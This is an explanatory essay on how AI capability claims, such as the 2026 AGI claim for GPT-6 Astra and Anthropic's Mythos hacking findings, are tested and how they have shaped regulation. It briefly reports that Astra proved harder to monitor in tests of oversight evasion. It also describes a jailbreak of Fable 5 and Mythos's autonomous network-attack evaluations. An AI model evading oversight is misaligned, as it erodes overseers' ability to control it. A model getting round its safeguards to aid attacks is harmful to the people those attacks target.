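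The argument for caution is that a delay does little harm and can be reversed. The nine-month delay also gave outside researchers time to study the smaller versions. The lack of observed misuse by November is little evidence of whether the delay was necessary, because the full model had been hard to get for most of that time. The lack of any obvious wave of misuse after November is better evidence that the model was not very dangerous. None of this shows what OpenAI's motives were, since a company can sincerely worry about a product and also enjoy the attention.

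GPT-2 now looks feeble, and its longer texts often lost coherence. But OpenAI was right about the kinds of harm to expect. By 2024 it was reporting that covert propaganda campaigns had used its much stronger later models. OpenAI had originally made the reasonable claim that the full GPT-2 *might* be misused, but headline writers exaggerated this into a model "too dangerous to release". People who remember only the headline may see GPT-2 as proof that such warnings are marketing. But GPT-2 is a poor reason to dismiss later restrictions, such as Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model in 2026, because a weak model's harmlessness is little evidence that a far more capable one is safe.

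## How claims that AI has reached a capability level are made and tested

Headlines about GPT-2 went further than OpenAI's statements. The same happened to the AGI claim of September 2026, which began as one executive's hedged opinion about GPT-6 Astra and was being stated as fact within three days.

### How the claim lost its hedges

Before the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, but that it "hasn't played out like that at all". He thought the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. At the briefing on 3 September, he leaned towards Astra, predicting that people would later date AGI to "about this time, and I think it might be about this model".

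NDTV noted that OpenAI's launch documents described what Astra could do but did not formally declare AGI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). But Siegler noted that Altman too suggested people might look back on this as the moment AGI arrived. No contract now depended on the word, so neither man had a legal reason to avoid it.

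Reporters soon attributed Brockman's opinion to his employer. Fried's headline attributed the words "Welcome to the AGI era" to OpenAI, and Franzen wrote that the company thought Astra likely marked the onset of AGI. On Sunday 6 September, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, posted "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that he was replying to the head of Crusoe, who had called Abilene, Texas, "the birthplace of AGI". Crusoe built OpenAI's data centre there. Huang's post had more than 10 million views by Monday morning. That Sunday, OpenAI also published an essay in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for extreme caution and said he expected voluntary slowdowns to become common.

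Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, counts Huang's September declaration of AGI as his third. In March, Huang defined AGI as the ability to create a $1 billion company. He did not mention that test in September, and nobody had shown that Astra could pass it.

The AI critic Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of an AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he was sure researchers could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. His prediction needs testing as much as Brockman's does.

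### Rival definitions

Whether Astra counts as AGI depends heavily on the definition.

| Definition or test | Source | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Can do things it was not directly trained to do | Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, 2023 | Yes, as did the language models of 2023 |
| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work | OpenAI's charter | Not established |
| Can create a $1 billion company | Jensen Huang, March 2026 | No known case |
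| Can acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person | ARC Prize, which tests AI models | Not established |
| Can do at least eight of ten difficult tasks | Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage | Not established |

Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, argues that predicting text requires so much knowledge of the world that a model which masters language can take on an open-ended range of tasks. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Musser contrasts this with the view of Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Bach's objection is about how a system learned, so listing what Astra can do would not answer it.

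Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to both of OpenAI's definitions of AGI. One refers to economically valuable work, which she says depends on wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward. The other, "generally smarter than humans", does not specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools. Johnson does not think Astra has reached AGI, because she sees no definition stable enough to judge it by.

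The ten tasks are more concrete. They include writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay and mastering a new video game within hours. Roytburg presents them as a test of whether AI matches a "well-educated adult", but hardly any well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. Forrester complains that several of the tasks describe something closer to superintelligence. Marcus could reply that an AI that matches people at most intellectual work should match screenwriters at screenwriting, but that is a different standard from matching one educated person.

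### Two scores on one test

The most-cited evidence for the AGI claim was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based games that come without instructions. The player must explore, work out the rules and the goal, then plan a solution. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two top scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The difference is in the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. A model playing a long game receives a series of separate requests, and ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes from one request to the next. The second harness, which uses features OpenAI built for its own models, also keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses the record when it gets long.

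ARC Prize ran both versions at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Keeping Astra's reasoning affected its score more than increasing the amount of reasoning. Astra scored higher in the second harness with no extra reasoning than in the first with the maximum. The best run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

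Both scores are valid. The standard harness is the same for every company's model, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with it. But the human players in the comparison could remember what they were thinking a move earlier, so the second harness is arguably closer to the conditions they played under.

Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the older model had used the standard harness, and that The Next Web's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, still a large improvement in two months. The article's headline overcorrects, because the harness only preserves reasoning that the model produced. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model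 yet* (Forlini, 2026) gives both of Astra's results after a clarification the next day, but prints the lower one as 66%.

ARC Prize also compared the number of actions Astra took with the number people took. It had tested about 500 members of the public, and for each level it used the median among those who finished, leaving out anyone who failed. In the second harness, at maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average.

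ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, which much real work lacks. Passing removes only one reason to doubt that a system is AGI, although failing puzzles that most people find easy is good evidence that it is not.

A similar argument arose in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 model did very well on an earlier ARC test. Fortune (2024) reported that the test's creator, François Chollet, denied that o3 was AGI because it still failed a fair number of simple tasks. In September 2026, his co-founder Mike Knoop said only that the evidence for AGI was lacking. Knoop's objection was weaker because ARC-AGI-3 no longer included simple tasks that the newer model failed.

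### The wider evidence

AGI Society, a research association, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers have proposed over several decades, but nobody had run many of those tests on Astra. The association could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in conversation. The coffee test requires a robot to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen, which a model that works through a computer cannot attempt on its own.

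The association also separates what Astra can do from what OpenAI's systems can do together. Within days of the AGI claim, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model had found the proof, and Astra had formalised and checked it. The result shows how far AI has come, but not that Astra can discover such proofs itself.

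Astra's other scores were uneven. OpenAI reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. It revised five of its published figures after the launch. TechSpot counts Astra's 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam as evidence against AGI, which is a poor argument because few people could answer more than a small share of those questions without help. The modest AutomationBench score is more relevant to OpenAI's definition of AGI, which is about work.

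Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, suggests looking at interest rates instead. If investors expected AI to speed up economic growth, they would demand higher returns on safe loans. Halperin estimates that each extra percentage point of growth should add about one point to real interest rates. Long-term rates hardly moved when Astra came out. This is evidence about what investors expect, and they may be slow to notice new abilities or may doubt that these will spread quickly through the economy. Halperin told Roytburg that AGI had "absolutely" not arrived, and described supervising GPT-5.6, not Astra, for three hours while it moved some playlists to another music service.

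### Threshold decisions

Unlike the AGI claim, OpenAI's "critical" rating of Astra's hacking ability referred to a written definition. The rating began as a precaution. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that the model had reached this level. The company had concluded this the night before, based on tests over the previous few days and expert assessments. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the model had reached the critical level.

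OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards before release for models that reach the "high" capability level, and during development as well for those that reach "critical." Only people within OpenAI, which profits from the models, decide on these safeguards. A group of the company's leaders recommends them, senior management accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the process.

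Anthropic has used precautionary designation for biology. In May 2025 it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help someone with basic scientific training make a biological or chemical weapon. It has since set a lower threshold for known types of weapon and a higher one for novel types. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treats that model as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that its stronger Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher one. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

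Developers use precautionary designations because it is hard to prove that a model cannot do something. They can quickly ask it thousands of questions about viruses, but high scores do not show that it could help a beginner with hands-on work. Finding that out takes an experiment with people in a laboratory.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial that Hong and colleagues ran in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models and the internet or with the internet alone. Both groups attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble the steps for producing a virus from its genetic code. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 69% succeeded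 compared with 55%, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn novices into competent virologists. It cannot rule out a smaller effect, because so few people in either group finished. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if AI raised the completion rate from about 7% to at least 22%. The trial also does not show that Anthropic's precaution was a mistake, since the company had claimed only that it could not rule the danger out. By the time the results came out, about six months after the experiment ended, developers had released stronger models. Evidence that could justify lifting a precaution may always lag behind the newest models in this way.

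### Why claims about ability date quickly

METR, which measures what AI can do, tracks the "time horizon" of AI models. This is the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By the time of the report, public models reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time was shorter than the range the UN panel had cited in July.

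At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the length of software tasks that models can complete half the time grows about tenfold in a year. Suppose someone correctly stated in November 2026 that no public model could complete most software tasks that take a person 100 hours. Going from 27 hours to 100 takes about 1.9 doublings, so at that rate the statement would become false in about seven months. A claim about reliability could last longer, because a model with a 27-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take a person 27 hours.

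ARC-AGI-3 went out of date even faster. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% and 0.18% for two leading models. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists OpenAI's best score as 7.78% in July 2026, 99.95% in September and 100% in November. It also lists scores above 97% for Google and Anthropic models by November. The page does not state which harness produced each score, so changes in the harness could account for some of the rise.

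Claims that AI *cannot yet* do something are especially fragile, partly because models improve. A single success refutes such a claim, and a failed test may reflect the setup rather than the model. Anyone who tried Astra only with the standard harness would have badly underestimated it. Even specialists misjudge these limits. ARC Prize expected AI to keep needing far more moves than people, even in games it could solve, but Astra needed fewer.

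A claim that AI *can* do something is more likely to hold up once someone has checked an example, because later models rarely lose an ability altogether. When such claims are wrong, the speaker has usually misdescribed what the model did.

### Withdrawn mathematics

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". Bloom marks a problem as open when he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that others had already published. Finding these was useful, but it was not what Weil had claimed, and he deleted the post.

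On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of them (0.4%) the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). According to the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, about 45% of the manuscripts came with code that lets a computer check the proof, and such a check catches sign errors.

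In the Erdős episode, Weil overstated what GPT-5 had done, but this was little evidence about whether the next models could do original mathematics. In May 2026, seven months after he deleted his post, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. AI has since settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the Unique Games Conjecture in computer science and, in November, the Riemann hypothesis about prime numbers.

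OpenAI could correct these claims within days because mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof. Brockman's claim about AGI is harder to refute because each side can choose a definition of AGI that suits it.

### What speakers stand to gain

Huang had a financial interest in announcing AGI. Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, and he promised in his post that 400,000 more Nvidia chips would soon come online. TechSpot wrote that he sounded as if he was just trying to sell more of them. Crusoe's chief executive was also raising about $3 billion from investors when he called Abilene the birthplace of AGI.

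Investors gave Huang little reward. On the next trading day, Nvidia's shares fell by 2%, while those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power and depends more on OpenAI, rose by 15%. The analyst Gil Luria attributed the gains to Astra itself, which gave OpenAI the best available model for the first time in about a year. Such rivalry gives companies a reason to make their strongest claims on launch day, before anyone else can check them.

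A company raising money by selling shares benefits from sounding far ahead, but in the United States investors can sue if it misleads them about something important. This gives executives one reason to say "I think" and to leave the term AGI out of official documents.

Warnings about danger can be good publicity too, since a company that restricts its model's hacking abilities is also telling customers how strong they are. But the "critical" designation also led OpenAI to delay the release and withhold some of what it could have sold. It could also weaken OpenAI's legal position if someone used Astra in an attack, because the company could hardly argue that the danger was unforeseeable. Fear of liability can therefore lead a company to play down what a model can do, or to announce the danger early so that it can show it took care. Fear of regulation also gives companies a reason to play down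 abilities, although a large company may welcome rules that smaller rivals would struggle to meet.

Sceptics have interests too. Marcus has a public reputation for doubting AI companies and a bet that refers to the ten tasks. ARC Prize exists to measure the gap between AI and AGI, so it would have less to do if the gap closed. These interests don't make their objections wrong, but they are a reason to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. ARC Prize made one such statement when it admitted that AI had beaten its expectations. OpenAI made another at the launch, when it acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

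## How capability claims have moved AI regulation since 2023

In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was too good at finding software flaws for general release, giving up potential sales. Within ten weeks, US officials had warned the heads of large banks about Mythos, President Donald Trump had signed an order on government review of such models, and the Commerce Department had barred foreigners from using Anthropic's newest models. No other capability claim has been followed by such visible government action, though it is easier to show the order of these events than to show that each caused the next.

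### What Anthropic claimed about Mythos

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, reports that the model could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's makers) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that would use it for defence. Its *Project Glasswing* names Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase among the first partners and mentions more than 40 others.

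Anthropic withheld Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its capability thresholds, did not require this, according to a footnote in the system card. Under that policy, the company assessed the risks from chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. Because it withheld the model on grounds outside the policy, it was free to decide later what would make a release acceptable.

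The claim also became outdated quickly. According to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026), Anthropic's Logan Graham expected other companies to release similarly powerful models within 6 to 18 months. OpenAI released Astra, with its "critical" rating for hacking, just under five months later. Anthropic itself released Fable 5, a model of the same class with added safeguards, for general use on 9 June.

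### What outside testers found

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, had early access to Mythos. The law firm Stephenson Harwood points out that the institute had run the same kinds of hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. In one set of tests, a model had to break into a system and retrieve a hidden "flag". The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025.

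The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that it estimated would take a person 20 hours. Mythos finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed an average of 22 steps per attempt. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, the chance that at least one in ten succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. On a real network, failed attempts might alert someone, but the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not say whether Mythos could attack a well-defended system.

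The journalist Tom Quinn thought this left Anthropic's claim unsettled. Mythos had also failed to finish a second simulation, of an attack on industrial equipment. A month later the institute tested a newer version, which completed the company network simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Chance could explain the rise from three to six on the company network, but the industrial result removed one of the main reasons to doubt the claim.

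These tests support Anthropic's finding that Mythos was a large advance, but they do not show whether it was right to judge a general release too dangerous. That depends on how many networks are poorly defended and how soon attackers would have had comparable tools anyway.

### The meeting with the banks

On the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell met bank chief executives at the Treasury. Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reported that they wanted the banks to take precautions against Mythos and similar models. White House adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework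 for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* puts the number of banks at five.

The public announcement is very unlikely to have prompted the meeting, since both happened on the same day. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with the government, and the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell writes that the meeting "undoubtedly" reflected those talks. This inference is reasonable, but no published document confirms it. If it is right, officials first acted on a private briefing, and the public statement mattered mainly for what came later.

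### The executive order of 2 June

By early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) had reported that the White House planned to become a gatekeeper for the most powerful models, and attributed the change to models like Mythos. Officials disagreed about how far to go. According to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, an earlier draft of the order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, but the White House scrapped that draft in May.

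*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June, gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and to design a voluntary framework with AI companies. Under the framework, a company can ask whether a model it is developing counts as a "covered frontier model". It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Under Section 3(c), none of this authorises a mandatory licence.

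The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several gaps in the order: it does not define a covered frontier model, it relies on existing budgets, and a major developer could decline to take part. Just Security adds that to impose licensing lawfully, Trump would have had to rely on an existing statute, which the order does not do, or get a new one from Congress.

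The order mentions neither Mythos nor Anthropic, so the claim that Mythos caused it is an inference. The case does well on Fineberg's checks, however. Policy was not already moving in this direction, since Trump had revoked President Joe Biden's AI order on his first day back in office. Senior officials knew about Mythos, the order came eight weeks after the announcement, and the classified tests are about hacking, the ability Anthropic had warned of.

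The effect of Anthropic's statement is harder to separate from that of the model itself. Government organisations had tested Mythos directly, and OpenAI was working on similar models, so officials would probably have faced the same problem within months even if Anthropic had said nothing in public. The announcement most likely brought the order forward and made it easier to defend, but it did not determine the order's contents, as the change from 90 mandatory days to 30 voluntary ones shows.

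### The order to cut off foreign users

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export-control law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export, so the order covered some of Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* notes that the order came three days after Fable 5 launched and ten days after Trump's executive order.

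A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), but the public account of the government's reasons comes from Anthropic. The company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had heard of a jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards) that consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said the flaws were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

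If that account is complete, the government stopped a product with hundreds of millions of users on weak evidence. It may not be, because officials did not publish their side and Anthropic had a strong incentive to play down the problem. In April the company had described an unusually dangerous ability, and in June it described risks comparable to those of models already on the market. Both statements could be true, since Fable 5 had safeguards meant to block that ability. But the April statement gave officials reason to worry about any failure of those safeguards.

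The department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that access returned on 1 July. This looks like a negotiated settlement, and it does not show whether the original security finding was right.

### The unpublished framework and the licensing argument

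OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 while the controls on Anthropic were in force. On 26 June it released the model only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) noted in July that the standards for the voluntary review were still unpublished. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that two people told CNBC the administration was now dictating who could use new models. A White House official denied that the White House approves private companies' releases.

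CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that an official confirmed on 3 August that the framework was final but gave no details. The June order classifies the tests of hacking ability and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that the White House nonetheless decided to show the framework only to participating companies, and that the order does not require it to share it more widely. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had been able to suggest edits to a draft, according to a Politico report relayed by Fortune (2026).

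Some of the framework's contents have leaked. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that it covers closed-source models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks. Neither "state-of-the-art" nor "national-security risk" was clearly defined, according to a person familiar with the briefing. Companies would hold a model in a secure environment during the review and limit their own employees' use of it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to be outside the framework, although Chinese open-weight models are among those that worry Washington most. In September the group Protect Democracy sued to get information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

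Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that this amounts to licensing and that the controls on Anthropic served as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI accepted the government's request two weeks later, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given GPT-5.6 the "green light". A company that has watched a rival lose its main product overnight would find it hard to refuse a voluntary review. In *The Many Open Questions*, published in Lawfare on 13 October, Conner (2026) asks which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, also spoke of a "de facto licensing regime".

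The GPT-5.6 launch fits this description fairly well, because OpenAI waited even though its chief executive publicly called the delay "bad news". There is less evidence about the framework itself. A licensing system makes it illegal to release a product without permission, and section 3(c) rules out reading the order that way. OpenAI may also have complied because it wanted good relations with a large customer or shared the government's concern. The argument would be much stronger if the government punished a company for releasing a covered model without review.

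Conner accepts that another administration might have taken similar action over Mythos. Conner's main objections are that there are no published standards or clear ways to challenge a decision, and that the administration's separate fight with Anthropic over military contracts makes its motives harder to trust. Anthropic made a related point in June, saying that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute.

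### What AI laws react to

Most AI laws can apply before anyone announces a dangerous ability because they rely on quantities that are easier to measure, such as the computing power used to train a model or the developer's revenue.

The EU's AI Act combines the two approaches. Article 51 applies to general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model is presumed to have them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A common estimate of a model's training operations is six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in its training data. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just below the threshold. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the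 threshold, even if the two versions have much the same abilities.

Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, using criteria such as benchmark results and number of users. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel under Article 90. Developers of designated models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

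California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations, and places heavier duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger companies must publish a safety framework that includes capability thresholds they set themselves, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if they fail to follow it. A company's internal finding about a model can therefore have legal consequences in California even if no official has checked it.

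New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. It will also require large frontier developers to commission annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

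The table shows what legal force a finding about an AI system has, depending on who makes it.

| Finding | Legal effect |
|---|---|
| The European Commission designates a model under the AI Act | The developer takes on safety duties |
| The EU scientific panel issues an alert | None by itself, but the Commission may investigate or designate |
| A large developer finds that its model has crossed a threshold in its California framework | The developer must apply the safeguards the framework promises |
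| The NSA director finds that a model is a "covered frontier model" | No duty to submit it, but the developer may offer it for review |
| The Commerce Department decides that access to a model threatens national security | The department can require a licence with immediate effect |

The California rule gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, because a precise promise is easier to break. The rule also would not have covered Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos if the company's California framework, like its scaling policy, did not require withholding the model.

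Computing power is a crude measure, and researchers disagree about whether laws should rely on it. But a developer can calculate it before training ends and can't easily dispute it afterwards. A test of ability comes closer to what legislators care about, but the result depends on the details of the test. For example, a legal threshold of 80% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered Astra with one harness but not with the other.

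### Why the AGI claim triggered nothing

Brockman's statement in September that AI had reached AGI created no legal duty. None of the laws above depends on that term, and by then OpenAI's contract with Microsoft no longer did either. OpenAI's duties under the EU act depend on computing power or designation. The research group Epoch AI estimates that even GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations to train.

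In the United States, OpenAI could volunteer Astra for review, but the threshold for that review concerns hacking and other security risks, not general intelligence. The Next Web noted that in Europe, the Commission's evaluation powers begin only once a model is on the market. Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate a model when a company has not supplied enough information to check its compliance, or when the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the panel. The Commission can demand access to the model and its source code. It can do this without an AGI claim, and would not have to act on such a claim alone.

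OpenAI's "critical" rating for Astra attracted less attention but had more practical effect. It identified a particular ability, so the company knew what to restrict and the government knew what to test. An official who hears only that AGI has arrived does not know whether to worry about hospital computers, employment or anything at all.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

The Center for AI Safety's sentence on extinction, published on 30 May 2023, was even less specific, but politicians took it up quickly. On 7 June the British government announced a global summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, quoted the sentence in her annual address in September, and Prime Minister Rishi Sunak quoted it in October, a week before the summit. On 30 October, Biden signed an order that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.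 Two days later, 28 countries and the EU met at Bletchley Park and warned in a declaration of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models.

The quotations are good evidence that the statement reached leaders and that they used it to justify what they were doing, but weaker evidence that it changed what they did, because much of this was already under way. Sunak had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April. On 24 May, six days before the statement appeared, he met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the British government's account of the meeting mentioned "existential threats". Members of the European Parliament had voted in committee on 11 May to add rules for the models behind systems like ChatGPT. ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, and its success could have prompted both the statement and the policies.

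The policies also differed from what the signers had asked for. The Bletchley declaration did not mention extinction and imposed no legal duties. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident, a threshold far below extinction. Governments have not created a treaty and inspection system for AI like the one for nuclear weapons. Biden's order lasted less than 15 months, and the Congressional Research Service describes American policy since then as moving from safety towards security.

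The summit's institutions lasted longer. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos in 2026. The extinction statement may have helped build political support for the institute, but the taskforce was funded before the statement came out. Britain would probably have held some kind of summit without the statement, though perhaps with less emphasis on catastrophe. The statement mostly influenced the political agenda, which was also shaped by a product that millions of people were already using.

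### The dispute over cryptography in December 2026

By late 2026, officials were trying to influence which abilities companies looked for. The New York Times reported in early December that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026). The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

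On 5 December the two companies responded with the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause. The agency's request, as reported, was not a legal order, although the June controls had shown how quickly the government can issue one over a security concern.

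Outsiders cannot check the weaknesses or the assurance that they are harmless for now. An earlier case was easier to judge. In July, Anthropic published an attack that Mythos Preview had found, working with one researcher, on HAWK, a proposed standard for digital signatures. HAWK's designers examined the attack and withdrew their proposal the next day. Publication was safe because nobody was using HAWK yet. Publishing an attack on a system that already protects bank transfers or medical records could do serious harm if no replacement is ready, so there is a good case for keeping the details secret.

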